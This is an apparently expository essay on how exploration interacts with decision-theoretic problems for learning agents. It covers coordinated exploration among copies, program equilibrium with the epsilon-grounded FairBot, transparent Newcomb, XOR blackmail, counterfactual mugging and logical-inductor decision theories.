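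Independent exploration disrupts a shared plan more often as the number of copies grows. If n agents each explore with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that Matignon and colleagues call this "global exploration". With 100 copies and ε at 0.01, the chance that none explores is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If exploring always means departing from the plan, a plan that every copy must follow therefore fails about 63 percent of the time. (If the copies explore by choosing uniformly between two actions, half of their explorations pick the planned action, and the plan succeeds about 61 percent of the time.) If one shared coin decided when all the copies explore, the plan would succeed 99 percent of the time. To match that with separate coins, each copy would have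 to explore only about once in 10,000 rounds, and so would gather evidence a hundred times more slowly.

When some copies explore, they also distort what the others learn. Suppose that pressing green pays each of the 100 copies $10, but only if all of them press it, while pressing red always pays $5. Each copy normally presses green but explores by pressing red 1 percent of the time. A copy that presses green gets the $10 only when the other 99 do the same, so it averages about $3.70 and learns to prefer red. With the same payoffs and exploration rate, this would happen in any group of 70 or more copies.

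*Negative Update Intervals* describes this danger in environments where exploration can bring penalties. More global exploration makes the agents more likely to settle on an inferior joint policy. Researchers call this the "alter-exploration problem", and a survey, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), concludes that dealing with it takes some coordinated exploration.

### Learning algorithms that meet their own kind

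Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, prove a general version of the prisoner's dilemma result. They study bandit algorithms, which learn the reward of each action by trying it and, here, have no information that another player exists. They are interested in pricing software, where cooperation means that two competing sellers both charge a high price, which regulators want to prevent.

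Whether cooperation looks better to such a learner depends on how often the other player's action matches its own. Let h be the fraction of its cooperative rounds in which the other player also cooperated, and d the fraction of its defecting rounds in which the other player also defected. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, scaled so that the highest is 1, cooperation has the better record when

```
0.6 × h  >  1 − 0.8 × d,    that is,    0.6 × h + 0.8 × d  >  1
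```

Copies that share a coin always choose the same action, so h and d are both 1 and the weighted sum is 1.4. If the other player's action is uncorrelated with the learner's, h and d add up to 1, and the weighted sum cannot exceed 0.8. Douglas and colleagues prove that two learners who explore separately at constant rates never settle on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever its payoffs.

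They also prove that two learners running the same deterministic algorithm always end up cooperating. Identical histories lead to identical actions, so the learners never see a round in which their actions differ. Many of these algorithms still explore, such as the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which gives a bonus to actions it has tried less often. Cooperation therefore breaks down because the copies randomize separately, not because they explore.

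Coordination becomes less reliable when the learners differ slightly. Douglas and colleagues simulated pairs of UCB learners with randomly drawn payoffs. When the two had different exploration settings, 41.3 percent of 73,000 runs ended in cooperation. When they had the same setting but one started up to 99 rounds earlier, 37.7 percent of 71,000 runs did.

Learners that explore randomly can also end up cooperating if they explore less and less over time. In the simulations, this tended to happen when the payoff for mutual defection was less than about a quarter of the payoff for mutual cooperation. When those payoffs are 1 and 3, the ratio is a third, so defection is more likely.

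Constant, separate exploration does less damage if the learners remember the previous round. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied Q-learners, a common type of value-based learner, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the state was what both players did in the last round. Such learners never settle permanently on one pair of strategies, so Meylahn and Schäfer measured how much time they spent on each pair. For some payoffs and settings, the learners spent most of their time on cooperative pairs.

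The main cooperative strategy in their analysis is "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. If one player explores by defecting, both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the explorer gets 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3. The totals are equal, so a learner that discounts the future at all would still slightly prefer to defect. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, exploring by defecting gives a lower total than cooperating, and the learner will record a loss as long as it values the next round more than half as much as the current one.

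Meylahn and Schäfer derived a rule for when cooperation should dominate, based on how large a gap in estimated values exploration noise would have to overturn. The rule predicted the outcomes of their simulations with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95 (F1 is a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1). *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners in self-play can reach a cooperative policy while they continue to explore. Retaliation supports this kind of cooperation, so these results don't help copies that meet only once.

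Agents could instead expect their copies to act as they do without first learning this by experiment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealized agents that predict their own actions as well as their future observations. These agents initially consider worlds with shorter descriptions more likely. Two similar agents can be described more briefly than two unrelated ones, so these agents expect similar agents to behave alike. Against an identical copy, such an agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, and so it cooperates.

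Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents come close to an equilibrium in which each acts optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The proof requires the agents' initial beliefs to give some weight to the true world. Their beliefs about the correlations are accurate only under further conditions. If the agents couldn't tell their explorations from their choices, giving each its own exploration coin would probably bring back the earlier problem, because each would see many cases where its copy acted differently.

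*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also provides some evidence. Most of the 16 language models in the study cooperated with other models about as often as with copies of themselves, or less often. The more cooperative models also cooperated far less against a program that always defects, so they may have been responding to less cooperative partners rather than recognizing their copies.

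### A random clause that helps copies cooperate

Randomness can also make cooperation possible. Suppose two people each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma once on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code. If both submit the same program, one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, the programs will cooperate, and neither author can gain by submitting something else. But Oesterheld points out in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) that one extra space in the code would be enough to make two such programs defect against each other.

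A program could instead run its opponent and copy what it does. The difficulty, as *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains, is that two programs of this kind would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a random clause. The resulting program, the ε-grounded FairBot, works as follows:

```
with probability ε:   cooperate
otherwise:            run the opponent against this program
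                      and copy its action
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain continues past k simulations is (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates because its random clause fires. The program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the original player. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1, even though they draw their random numbers separately.

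Unlike an exploration clause, this clause always selects the action the copies need to coordinate on. If it picked at random, the last program in each chain would defect half the time, and the others would copy it. The two players run separate chains, so they would both cooperate only a quarter of the time and would average 2.25 instead of 3.

The clause does benefit defectors. Against an ε-grounded FairBot, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. When ε is below one half, this is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. An opponent that defects only sometimes can do slightly better, which lowers the limit to one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the limit is two thirds.

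A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the program slower. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 when ε is 1 percent. Filan considers this somewhat wasteful, since the programs repeat the same exchange many times and the repetition yields no new information.

Oesterheld's note shows that the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with several programs that search for proofs about their opponents. PrudentBot is a partial exception, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent defects with at least some required probability against a program that always defects. The FairBot's random clause makes it cooperate with such a program with probability ε, so PrudentBot defects against the FairBot if the required probability is above 1 − ε.

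With three players, separate random numbers cause trouble again. A program that simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each simulated program receives the list with some of its first entries removed, so every branch ends.

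Programs of this kind can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit it to by punishing it. Cooper and colleagues also found a version that halts without shared random numbers, but it supports fewer outcomes. They prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can achieve everything the fragile code-comparing programs can.

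## Transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail: exploring breaks a commitment that others check

In Newcomb's problem, an agent learns to one-box if the predictor foresees its explorations, because the agent finds the opaque box empty whenever it explores by two-boxing. This remedy fails if the agent can look into the box before it chooses. The predictor then controls what the agent sees as well as what it gets, and the agent may never get to try two-boxing when the box is full.

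*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a similar example, in which an exploring agent applies to be a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. If the interviewer can't foresee a random theft, or thinks a one-off theft isn't worth punishing, the guard may learn by exploring that it gains by stealing. An interviewer who could foresee everything would reject any applicant who was going to steal, even at random, so no guard would ever learn what happens when it steals.

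The standard problem of this kind is transparent Newcomb, which Abram Demski states in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019). An agent faces two glass boxes. The small one holds $100, and the large one holds either $1,000 or nothing. Beforehand, Omega perfectly simulates the agent facing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega puts $1,000 in the real agent's large box. Otherwise Omega leaves it empty.

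Omega's decision depends only on what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) states this explicitly for a version with larger sums, in which an agent that finds the large box empty takes the small one. The paper compares an agent facing two full boxes to a hitchhiker who has reached town, in a problem where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver expects to be paid on arrival.

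An agent that would one-box on seeing two full boxes gets $1,000, and an agent that would take both gets $100, so an updateless agent one-boxes. An updateful agent that sees two full boxes is inclined to take both, because together they hold $1,100.

### How p-chicken empties the box

Suppose an agent prefers to one-box but follows the p-chicken rule, which makes it do something else whenever it is more than 1 − ε sure of what it will do. At first it isn't that sure, so it one-boxes in the simulation, finds the large box full, and takes it. The same thing happens on the following days. The agent one-boxes every time it sees a full box, since Omega would otherwise have left the box empty. A logical inductor learns a pattern with no exceptions, so the agent's confidence that it will one-box, given a full box, rises towards 1.

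Eventually the simulated agent's confidence that it will one-box passes 1 − ε. This triggers the exploration clause, so the simulated agent takes both boxes and the real agent finds the large box empty.

In the 5-and-10 problem, exploring makes the agent less sure of its habit. Here the unusual act happens only inside Omega's simulation, so the real agent, which has still never two-boxed in front of a full box, stays just as confident. The clause then makes the simulated agent two-box again the next day. The agent sees a full box only finitely many times, and after that the box is always empty.

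This holds however slowly the agent learns. If it saw a full box infinitely often, its confidence in one-boxing would approach 1. But it can see a full box only while its confidence is at most 1 − ε.

Suppose the agent uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success after k successes in a row at (k + 1)/(k + 2). With ε at 2 percent, its confidence first exceeds 98 percent after 49 full boxes. It earns $1,000 a day for 49 days and at most $100 a day after that. A hitchhiker with the same clause would get a few rides and then be left in the desert once it became too sure that it would pay.

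Demski had expected updateful agents to two-box in this problem, but calls this "a really weird reason" for doing so. Choosing a policy updatelessly would not help by itself, because the clause overrides the agent's choice no matter how the agent made it.

It would help if the clause used the market's probability that the agent's program returns "one-box" on the input "both boxes full", without first giving the market the information that the boxes are full. Whether the program returns "one-box" on that input is a mathematical fact, and a logical inductor learns such facts for past days whether or not the agent ever faced a full box. Each simulated two-boxing would then lower the price. As with the self-referential sentences, the price would settle near 1 − ε, and the agent would lose the $1,000 on only about 2 percent of days, for an average of about $982.

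### What pseudorandom exploration cannot record

An agent that explores pseudorandomly, when the sentence S_n is true, avoids this collapse because its confidence in an action doesn't trigger exploration. Suppose it explores on 2 percent of days and then picks one of the two actions with equal probability, so that it departs from its habit on 1 percent of days. If it always takes the small box when the large one is empty, its average earnings are

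```
habitual one-boxer:   0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $100   =  $991
habitual two-boxer:   0.01 × $1,000 + 0.99 × $100   =  $109
```

Exploration can't help the agent discover that one-boxing is the better habit here. When the one-boxer explores by two-boxing, it finds the large box empty. It gets $900 less than usual and still doesn't know what would happen if it took both boxes when both were full. When the two-boxer explores by one-boxing, it finds the large box full and collects $1,000. So whenever either agent has seen a full large box, it has taken only that box.

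To evaluate two-boxing, an agent that sees a full box needs E(U | full, two-box), which requires dividing by P(full, two-box). Exploration keeps the probability of two-boxing above zero, but the probability of two-boxing in front of a full box still goes to zero. The agent therefore faces the same division by zero as in the 5-and-10 problem, even though it explores. LICDT has the same problem because it never two-boxed in front of a full box on its exploration days.

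The wealthy trader from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* can therefore determine what the agent does. If the trader bets that two-boxing when the box is full would be very bad, the agent one-boxes and averages $991. If it bets that two-boxing would be very good, the agent two-boxes and averages $109. Exploration no longer bankrupts this trader, because whenever the agent explores by two-boxing, Omega empties the box and the bet is void. A trader with ordinary beliefs can also make the agent two-box, because it will add up the contents of the boxes and value two-boxing at $1,100.

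*CDT=EDT=UDT* notes the odd result that even a habitual two-boxer, on seeing a full box, is almost certain that it will one-box. This belief is accurate when the agent really sees a full box, since that happens only on days when it explores by one-boxing, but it is false of the simulated agent, which sees a full box every day and takes both boxes on 99 percent of days.

A less accurate Omega would fill the gap in the evidence, but the agent would then learn the wrong lesson. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* gives its predictor an adjustable accuracy. Suppose Omega is wrong 1 percent of the time. A habitual one-boxer now two-boxes in front of a full box about once in 10,000 days and gets $1,100. The trader who predicted catastrophe loses its bets, and the agent learns, correctly, that once the box is full, taking both is worth $100 more. It becomes a two-boxer. Leaving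 exploration aside, its average falls from $991 to $110:

```
reliable one-boxer:   0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $100     =  $991
reliable two-boxer:   0.01 × $1,100 + 0.99 × $100     =  $110
```

So missing data is only part of the problem. The agent's choice depends on arbitrary initial beliefs if the predictor is perfect. A slightly imperfect predictor lets the agent's beliefs become accurate, but the agent loses money because it compares its actions only after seeing the box.

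### XOR blackmail

The agent can also go wrong against a perfect predictor when it has evidence about both actions. One example is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein introduced as "evidential blackmail". The agent's house may have termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. The predictor is a blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both (XOR means "exclusive or"). The letter truthfully explains this rule.

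| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | no letter | letter |
| No termites | letter | no letter |

An agent that pays gets letters only when its house is sound, and an agent that refuses gets them only when it has termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If the situation recurs many times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of termites each round, termites cost either agent an average of $100 a round. The agent that pays also gets a letter in almost every round, so it loses nearly $1,000 more per round on average, and refusing is the better policy.

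Causal decision theory refuses, because the payment can't affect the termites. LICDT is named after causal decision theory but pays, because it judges each action by what happened when it explored with a letter in hand. In those rounds, the house was sound when it paid and it lost $1,000, but the house had termites when it refused and it lost $1,000,000. If exploration makes it refuse in 1 percent of rounds, a refusal coincides with termites only about once in a million rounds, but this is enough to learn the difference in the long run.

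These observations are all correct and the explorations are random, but the agent's data have selection bias because they include only rounds with a letter. They leave out the rounds in which the agent would have refused and the house was sound, and those in which it would have paid and the house had termites. Over all rounds, termites are equally common whether the agent would have paid or refused. The randomized trial that LICDT was meant to run would have worked if the agent hadn't conditioned on the letter.

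LIEDT also pays, for much the same reason. Both agents would refuse to pay a weaker blackmailer who knew only the probability the agent assigned to "I will pay". Given that probability, the agent's action gives it no further evidence about termites, so paying only loses it $1,000. These agents therefore do worse here against a stronger predictor, whereas in Newcomb's problem they do better.

### Refusing because it expects to pay

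An agent with the p-chicken rule mostly refuses the blackmailer, provided that termites are rare enough. To see why, let d be the chance of termites, and let f be the fraction of rounds in which the agent would pay if it received a letter. Letters that the agent pays arrive at a rate of f(1 − d), and letters that it refuses arrive at a rate of (1 − f)d. When a letter comes, the agent's probability of paying is therefore

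```
f(1 − d) / ( f(1 − d) + (1 − f)d )
```

If d is 1 in 10,000, an agent that would pay in only 2 percent of rounds is 99.5 percent sure that it is about to pay when it opens a letter. If ε is 2 percent, this exceeds the limit of 98 percent, so the clause makes the agent refuse. The blackmailer foresees the refusal and sends nothing unless there are termites.

The agent's confidence stays at the limit when f is about 0.5 percent. It would then refuse in 99.5 percent of rounds, and its payments would average about $5 a round instead of nearly $1,000. This is a good result reached for a bad reason, because the agent refuses when it is too sure that it will pay. It pays in response to 98 percent of the letters it actually receives.

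The refusals do not depend on whether paying is worthwhile. If termites were as common as exploration, with d and ε both at 2 percent, the same formula would give f = 1/2. The agent would pay in half of all rounds, although paying would still be pointless.

Rare termites also keep the letters coming, because they produce the only rounds in which the agent sees itself refuse. If d were zero, the agent would see only letters it paid, its confidence would pass the limit, and the letters would eventually stop. Full boxes stop appearing in transparent Newcomb for the same reason. The clause costs the agent $900 a day in transparent Newcomb but happens to save it money in XOR blackmail.

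### Learning from what the agent would have done

An agent that chose its policy before any letter arrived could refuse to pay because refusing is the better policy, which is the idea behind policy selection. But it would need to know what difference each policy makes, and it can't always work that out from ordinary conditional probabilities.

Demski's 2017 post *The Happy Dance Problem* illustrates this. An agent may receive $1,000. If it does, it can do a happy dance, but the embarrassment lowers its utility by $100. Dancing doesn't affect whether the agent gets the money. The agent initially assigns a 50 percent probability to getting no money, 40 percent to getting money and dancing, and 10 percent to getting money and not dancing.

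Suppose the agent evaluates each policy by ruling out only the outcome that contradicts it:

```
"dance if there is money":         0.4/0.9 × $900     =  $400
"don't dance if there is money":   0.1/0.6 × $1,000   =  $167
```

The agent would dance, because ruling out the dance also rules out most of the cases in which it gets the money. Another method keeps the chance of money at 50 percent and changes only what the agent does when the money comes. Dancing is then worth $450 and not dancing is worth $500, so the agent correctly decides not to dance. But this method fails in transparent Newcomb, where the policy affects whether the money appears.

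The post proposes giving the agent beliefs about what its code would do on each possible input, which it calls observation counterfactuals. These can be true or false even when the input doesn't occur. In transparent Newcomb, the claim "my code one-boxes on seeing a full box" is correlated with the box being full, because Omega runs the code. The dance problem has no such correlation. The post doesn't make clear how the agent would form its beliefs about these correlations.

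Demski suggests a source in the part of *CDT=EDT=UDT* titled "We Have the Data". An agent can simulate itself under observations that it didn't make and learn what it would have done. It can then look at what happened in the real world on the days when it would have done each thing. As a worked illustration, suppose the habitual two-boxer runs its own code each day on the input "both boxes full". It would compile the following record:

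| Share of days | What its code does on seeing both boxes full | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | takes both | $100 |
| 1 percent | takes only the large box | $1,000 |

This record shows that one-boxing is better. Exploration is useful again because it makes the code's output vary, and the agent learns from that variation without seeing a full box each time. The same method would work for XOR blackmail. The agent's losses, including termite damage, average about $1,100 over the rounds in which its code would pay and $100 over the rounds in which it would refuse.

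Demski had not managed to turn these pieces into a working algorithm and thought a component might still be missing. The agent would have to use the record at the right moment. When the agent sees two full boxes, the record associates taking both with $100, but the agent can see $1,100. A logical inductor treats every observation as true, so it has no natural way to consider that the full box might be part of Omega's simulation.

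If the agent could consider this, it might one-box even while updating on its observation. Suppose it assigns probability s to being the simulated agent, cares about the real agent's money, and expects the real agent to one-box if the box is full. One-boxing instead of two-boxing gains $900 if the agent is simulated and loses $100 if it is real, so the agent should one-box if s is above 10 percent.

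Demski favoured a framework from Jessica Taylor that builds in this kind of uncertainty. In it, causal decision theory can reach the same choices as UDT, but it can also reach worse ones. A commenter on the post describes a forgetful driver who passes two identical exits. Taking the first is worth 1, taking the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A driver who expects to take every exit thinks that passing the first would lead to taking the second, for a payoff of 0, and so takes the first. Like the agent that keeps pressing the red button, the driver is stuck with an inferior plan because changing only one choice makes things worse. Demski accepted a related correction from Wei Dai, that UDT 1.0 coordinates better than the theories the post had equated with it.

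Demski no longer endorses the direction that *CDT=EDT=UDT* advocates, but stands by most of its specific observations and would be glad to see someone make something like it work. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski groups transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail with counterfactual mugging as problems that require an agent to be updateless about logical facts. Demski proposes a different treatment for the 5-and-10 problem and for Troll Bridge, in which a troll may punish an agent for crossing a bridge, but expects logical updatelessness to remain unsolved even if that proposal succeeds.

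## Counterfactual mugging: exploration never records the benefit of paying

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and, if it lands tails, pays $100 to an agent that would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent would do, so an exploring agent often faces the request, sometimes paying and sometimes refusing. It therefore gets accurate evidence about both actions, which a perfect predictor prevents in transparent Newcomb, and this evidence leads it to refuse.

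### What the agent records after heads

As a worked illustration, suppose the game repeats with a new toss each round. The agent habitually refuses, but on 2 percent of rounds it explores by choosing between paying and refusing with equal probability, so it would pay on 1 percent of rounds. Suppose also that Omega foresees the explorations. When the coin lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads in that very round, random step included. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent can expect these results:

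| Coin | What the agent does | Rounds | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | pays | 50 | −$10 |
| Heads | refuses | 4,950 | $0 |
| Tails | has no choice to make, but would have paid | 50 | $100 |
| Tails | has no choice to make, and would have refused | 4,950 | $0 |

When the coin lands heads, LIEDT uses only the first two rows:

```
E(U | heads, pay)     =  −$10
E(U | heads, refuse)  =    $0
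```

LICDT uses only the heads rounds in which it explored and finds the same two values. The agents receive the $100 in rounds where they have no payment to make, so neither agent ever credits the $100 to paying.

Exploring has nevertheless made the agent money. It received 50 prizes and made 50 payments, for a net gain of $4,500, while an agent that always refused would have gained nothing. If it explored ten times as often, it would gain $45,000. It would also have 500 observations of losing $10 by paying, instead of 50, so it would be even surer that it should refuse.

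A larger prize would not change this. In an interview with Filan (2021), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes a version where Omega asks for $100 and the prize is $1 million. A policy of paying earns an average of $499,950 per game, but after heads the agent would still record a $100 loss for paying and no loss for refusing.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent learns to one-box if the predictor foresees its exploratory actions, because the box's contents then depend on the action it explores. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction affects the payoff only when the coin lands tails. If Omega predicted the agent's usual action and ignored exploration, the prizes would disappear, but the agent's records after heads would be the same.

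An agent could learn to pay if Omega relied on its past behaviour. Suppose Omega pays on tails whenever the agent paid the last time it was asked. On average, one tails falls between consecutive heads, so each $10 payment brings in $100. A learner that cares enough about later rounds would discover this, because here the payment causes a prize in a later round that the agent reaches. But the agent would be paying to maintain a reputation, which plays no part in counterfactual mugging.

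### Records kept for whole policies

The agent could also keep its records differently. Suppose it decides before each toss whether to explore, and so fixes a policy for the round. It then records the round's payoff under that policy, whichever way the coin lands. The same 10,000 rounds now look like this:

| Policy for the round | Rounds | Total after heads | Total after tails | Average per round |
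|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 100 | −$500 | $5,000 | $45 |
| Refuse if asked | 9,900 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent has made the same $4,500, but now credits it to the 100 rounds in which it would have paid. These records show that paying earns an average of $45 per round, which makes it the better policy, and more exploration would make the agent more confident of this. An agent could compile the same table by simulating itself on the observation "heads" after every tails, much as in Demski's proposal for transparent Newcomb.

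For this to work, Omega has to respond to the policy chosen for that round. If it responds to the agent's habit instead, a habitual refuser that explores by paying loses $10 on heads and gets nothing on tails, for an average of −$5. The agent must also keep counting the tails rounds after it sees heads, because the average for paying in the heads rounds alone is −$10.

Each round must also use a new toss. If a single toss settled every round and came up heads, even an agent that kept records by policy would record −$10 for paying, every round. The $45 would appear only in the agent's beliefs from before the toss. The same is true of a mugging that happens only once, and of a coin whose result is a mathematical fact. Policy selection is meant to handle the mathematical coin by using beliefs from an earlier stage of reasoning.

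### Garrabrant's second obstacle

Garrabrant built a version of this problem for logical inductors, as the second obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The agent takes a 5 or a 10 each day and first learns a random bit b, which is 0 or 1. A much stronger predictor, Q, doesn't know the bit. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward for being predicted to take the 5 when b is 0. With a reward of 100, as in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the payoff is

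```
U  =  A + 100 × b × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)
```

Q must not know the bit, even though Q is powerful. Garrabrant gives the agent and Q separate logical inductors and makes the bits truly random, so computation can't reveal them. The agent's inductor receives each day's bit that day, but Q's receives it only after a delay that grows rapidly. Q also knows exactly what the agent would do given either value of the bit, so it can foresee exploration.

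The agent has four possible policies. Leaving exploration aside, they pay as follows:

| Choice when b = 0 | Choice when b = 1 | Payoff when b = 0 | Payoff when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

If the agent had to choose before learning the bit, it would face Newcomb's problem with a predictor that foresees exploration. By exploring, it would find that taking the 5 yields 55 on average and taking the 10 yields 10, so it would learn to take the 5.

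Once the agent knows the bit, it takes the 10 every time. When b is 0, there is no reward, so taking the 10 earns 5 more. When b is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0. Its actual choice doesn't affect that, so the 10 is again worth 5 more. The agent averages 10 a day instead of 57.5. Garrabrant made the predictor strong to rule out unforeseen exploration as the cause. The remaining cause is that taking the 5 when b is 0 brings a reward only if b is 1, so no single day's payoff includes both the cost and the benefit.

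Sharing the exploration coin, which helps copies cooperate, can make things worse here. Suppose one random draw determines what the agent explores on a given day, whatever the value of b. When b is 1 and the agent explores by taking the 5, it would also have taken the 5 if b had been 0, so Q rewards it. The agent therefore records 105 for the 5 and 10 for the 10. LICDT, which learns only from explorations, would start taking the 5 when b is 1. When b is 0, it would still record 5 for the 5 and 10 for the 10, so it would take the 10, making this the worst of the four policies.

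Garrabrant calls the agent's behaviour a failure of reflective stability, meaning that the agent would prefer to replace its decision theory. Before it learns the bit, it can foresee taking the 10 either way and averaging 10. Committing to take the 5 would raise that average to 55, so it would give up as much as 45 to bind itself. Garrabrant considers this a bad sign for any decision theory, and especially for our ability to understand its consequences. If the agent would rewrite itself at the first opportunity, we can learn little about its successor's behaviour by studying the original.

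Garrabrant argues that such problems arise all the time, for example when people keep secrets, even though the set-up looks contrived. Suppose journalists regularly ask an executive whether the company is about to merge. If the executive says "no" when there is no merger and "no comment" when there is one, then "no comment" reveals the merger. To protect the secret, the executive must also say "no comment" when there is nothing to hide. Doing so may annoy people, and it brings no benefit on the days when there is no merger.

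Garrabrant also says that poker is all about this phenomenon. For example, suppose the pot holds $100 and a player has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. The player can bet $100 or give up the hand. If the player bets only with good hands, an opponent who knows this always folds, and the player averages $50 a hand. Now suppose the player also bets with half of the worthless hands. Calling and folding are then equally good for the opponent, who in equilibrium calls half the time. The bluffs break even on average, but the good hands now average $150 instead of $100, so the player averages $75 a hand overall. A player who looked only at the results of bad hands would see no reason to bluff.

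An updateless agent with ordinary Bayesian beliefs would solve Garrabrant's problem by comparing the four policies under its prior and taking the 10 only when b is 1. But a logical inductor's beliefs don't consist of a fixed prior plus evidence, so it has no prior to go back to. Garrabrant mentions universal inductors as an attempt to provide one, but says they don't work for this purpose.

### An agent that uses exploration as well as possible

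LIEDT and LICDT are fairly simple agents, but an agent that uses exploration more carefully also refuses to pay. Nisan Stiennon designed it to use exploration as well as possible in a certain class of problems.

Stiennon describes the underlying difficulty in *An environment for studying counterfactuals*. The agent reports an expected utility for each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest expected utility, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. The agent has a prior that accurately describes its own behaviour, and it can tell from its observation whether exploration is about to occur.

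If the agent ignores the observation, it can condition on each action, because exploration gives every action a positive probability. But then it can't use anything the observation reveals. If the agent conditions on the observation, it usually learns that it is not exploring, and some actions then have probability zero, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

Stiennon's later agent keeps the useful part of the observation and forgets the rest. In this model there is a hidden state s, and the observation is a coded message that reveals both s and the exploration setting. (The agent's prior depends on its behaviour and its behaviour depends on the prior. Stiennon deals with this circularity by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult it.) To evaluate an action a, the agent does the following:

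```
1.  Infer the hidden state s from the observation.
2.  Forget the observation, but keep the belief about s.
3.  Condition on A = a and compute the expected utility.
```

Suppose an agent always takes an umbrella in the rain unless exploration makes it leave the umbrella at home. If it learns that it is raining and that it is not exploring, it is certain to take the umbrella, so it can't work out what would happen if it didn't. If it remembers the rain but forgets that it is not exploring, it can work this out from the rainy days when exploration made it go without. Such days exist because exploration is independent of the weather.

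The figure that the agent reports for each action is a weighted average of what happens when it explores by taking that action and what happens when it takes that action by choice. With |A| actions,

```
           (ε/|A|) × E(U | s, explores a)  +  w × E(U | s, chooses a)
value  =  ------------------------------------------------------------
                               ε/|A|  +  w

where  w  =  (1 − ε) × P(chooses a | s, not exploring)
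```

The agent also has to work out the code. It considers the possible ways of decoding observations and adopts the one that would give it the highest expected utility under its prior. It is updateless in that it makes this choice without using the current observation.

Stiennon proves that the agent's figure for the action it actually takes is usually accurate. If utility is bounded by U_max, then when the agent isn't exploring, with probability at least 1 − √ε,

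```
| reported value of a  −  E(U | A = a, S = s) |   <   4 × U_max × √ε
```

When ε is 1 percent, the error is below 0.4 × U_max with probability at least 90 percent, which is a weak guarantee. When ε is 0.01 percent, the error is below 0.04 × U_max with probability at least 99 percent. The bound doesn't cover the actions the agent rejects.

A second theorem shows that the agent earns as much as possible:

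```
E(U)  =  (ε/|A|) × sum over a of E(U | A = a)
         + (1 − ε) × average over s of  max over a of E(U | A = a, S = s)
```

The first term is the payoff from exploration, which no agent can change. The second is what an agent would earn if it always knew the hidden state and took the best action in it. Stiennon's agent does equally well even though it has to guess the code.

Stiennon notes that this agent still refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and calls this bad. It refuses because, after heads, it forgets whether it is exploring but remembers how the coin landed, so conditioning on payment gives −$10. Under the optimality theorem, the refusal isn't a mistake, because the theorem assumes that utility depends only on the action and the hidden state. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after tails also depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

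Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes "all-upside" cases, where ignoring some information makes the agent better off in the situation it is actually in, from "mixed-upside" cases, where it helps the agent in some situations and hurts it in others. According to Stiennon, his agent has only the all-upside type of updatelessness. Choosing its code before using the observation helps it in every state, but it won't lose $10 after heads for the sake of $100 after tails, as the mixed-upside type would require.

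Demski thinks the two types may need different mechanisms. All-upside cases seem to allow good general guarantees, while mixed-upside cases require messier compromises. Demski doubts that any natural proposal would handle mixed-upside cases without also handling all-upside ones. *Two Types of Updatelessness* also argues that the mixed type "falls apart" under logical uncertainty, a problem Stiennon's agent avoids by refusing to pay.

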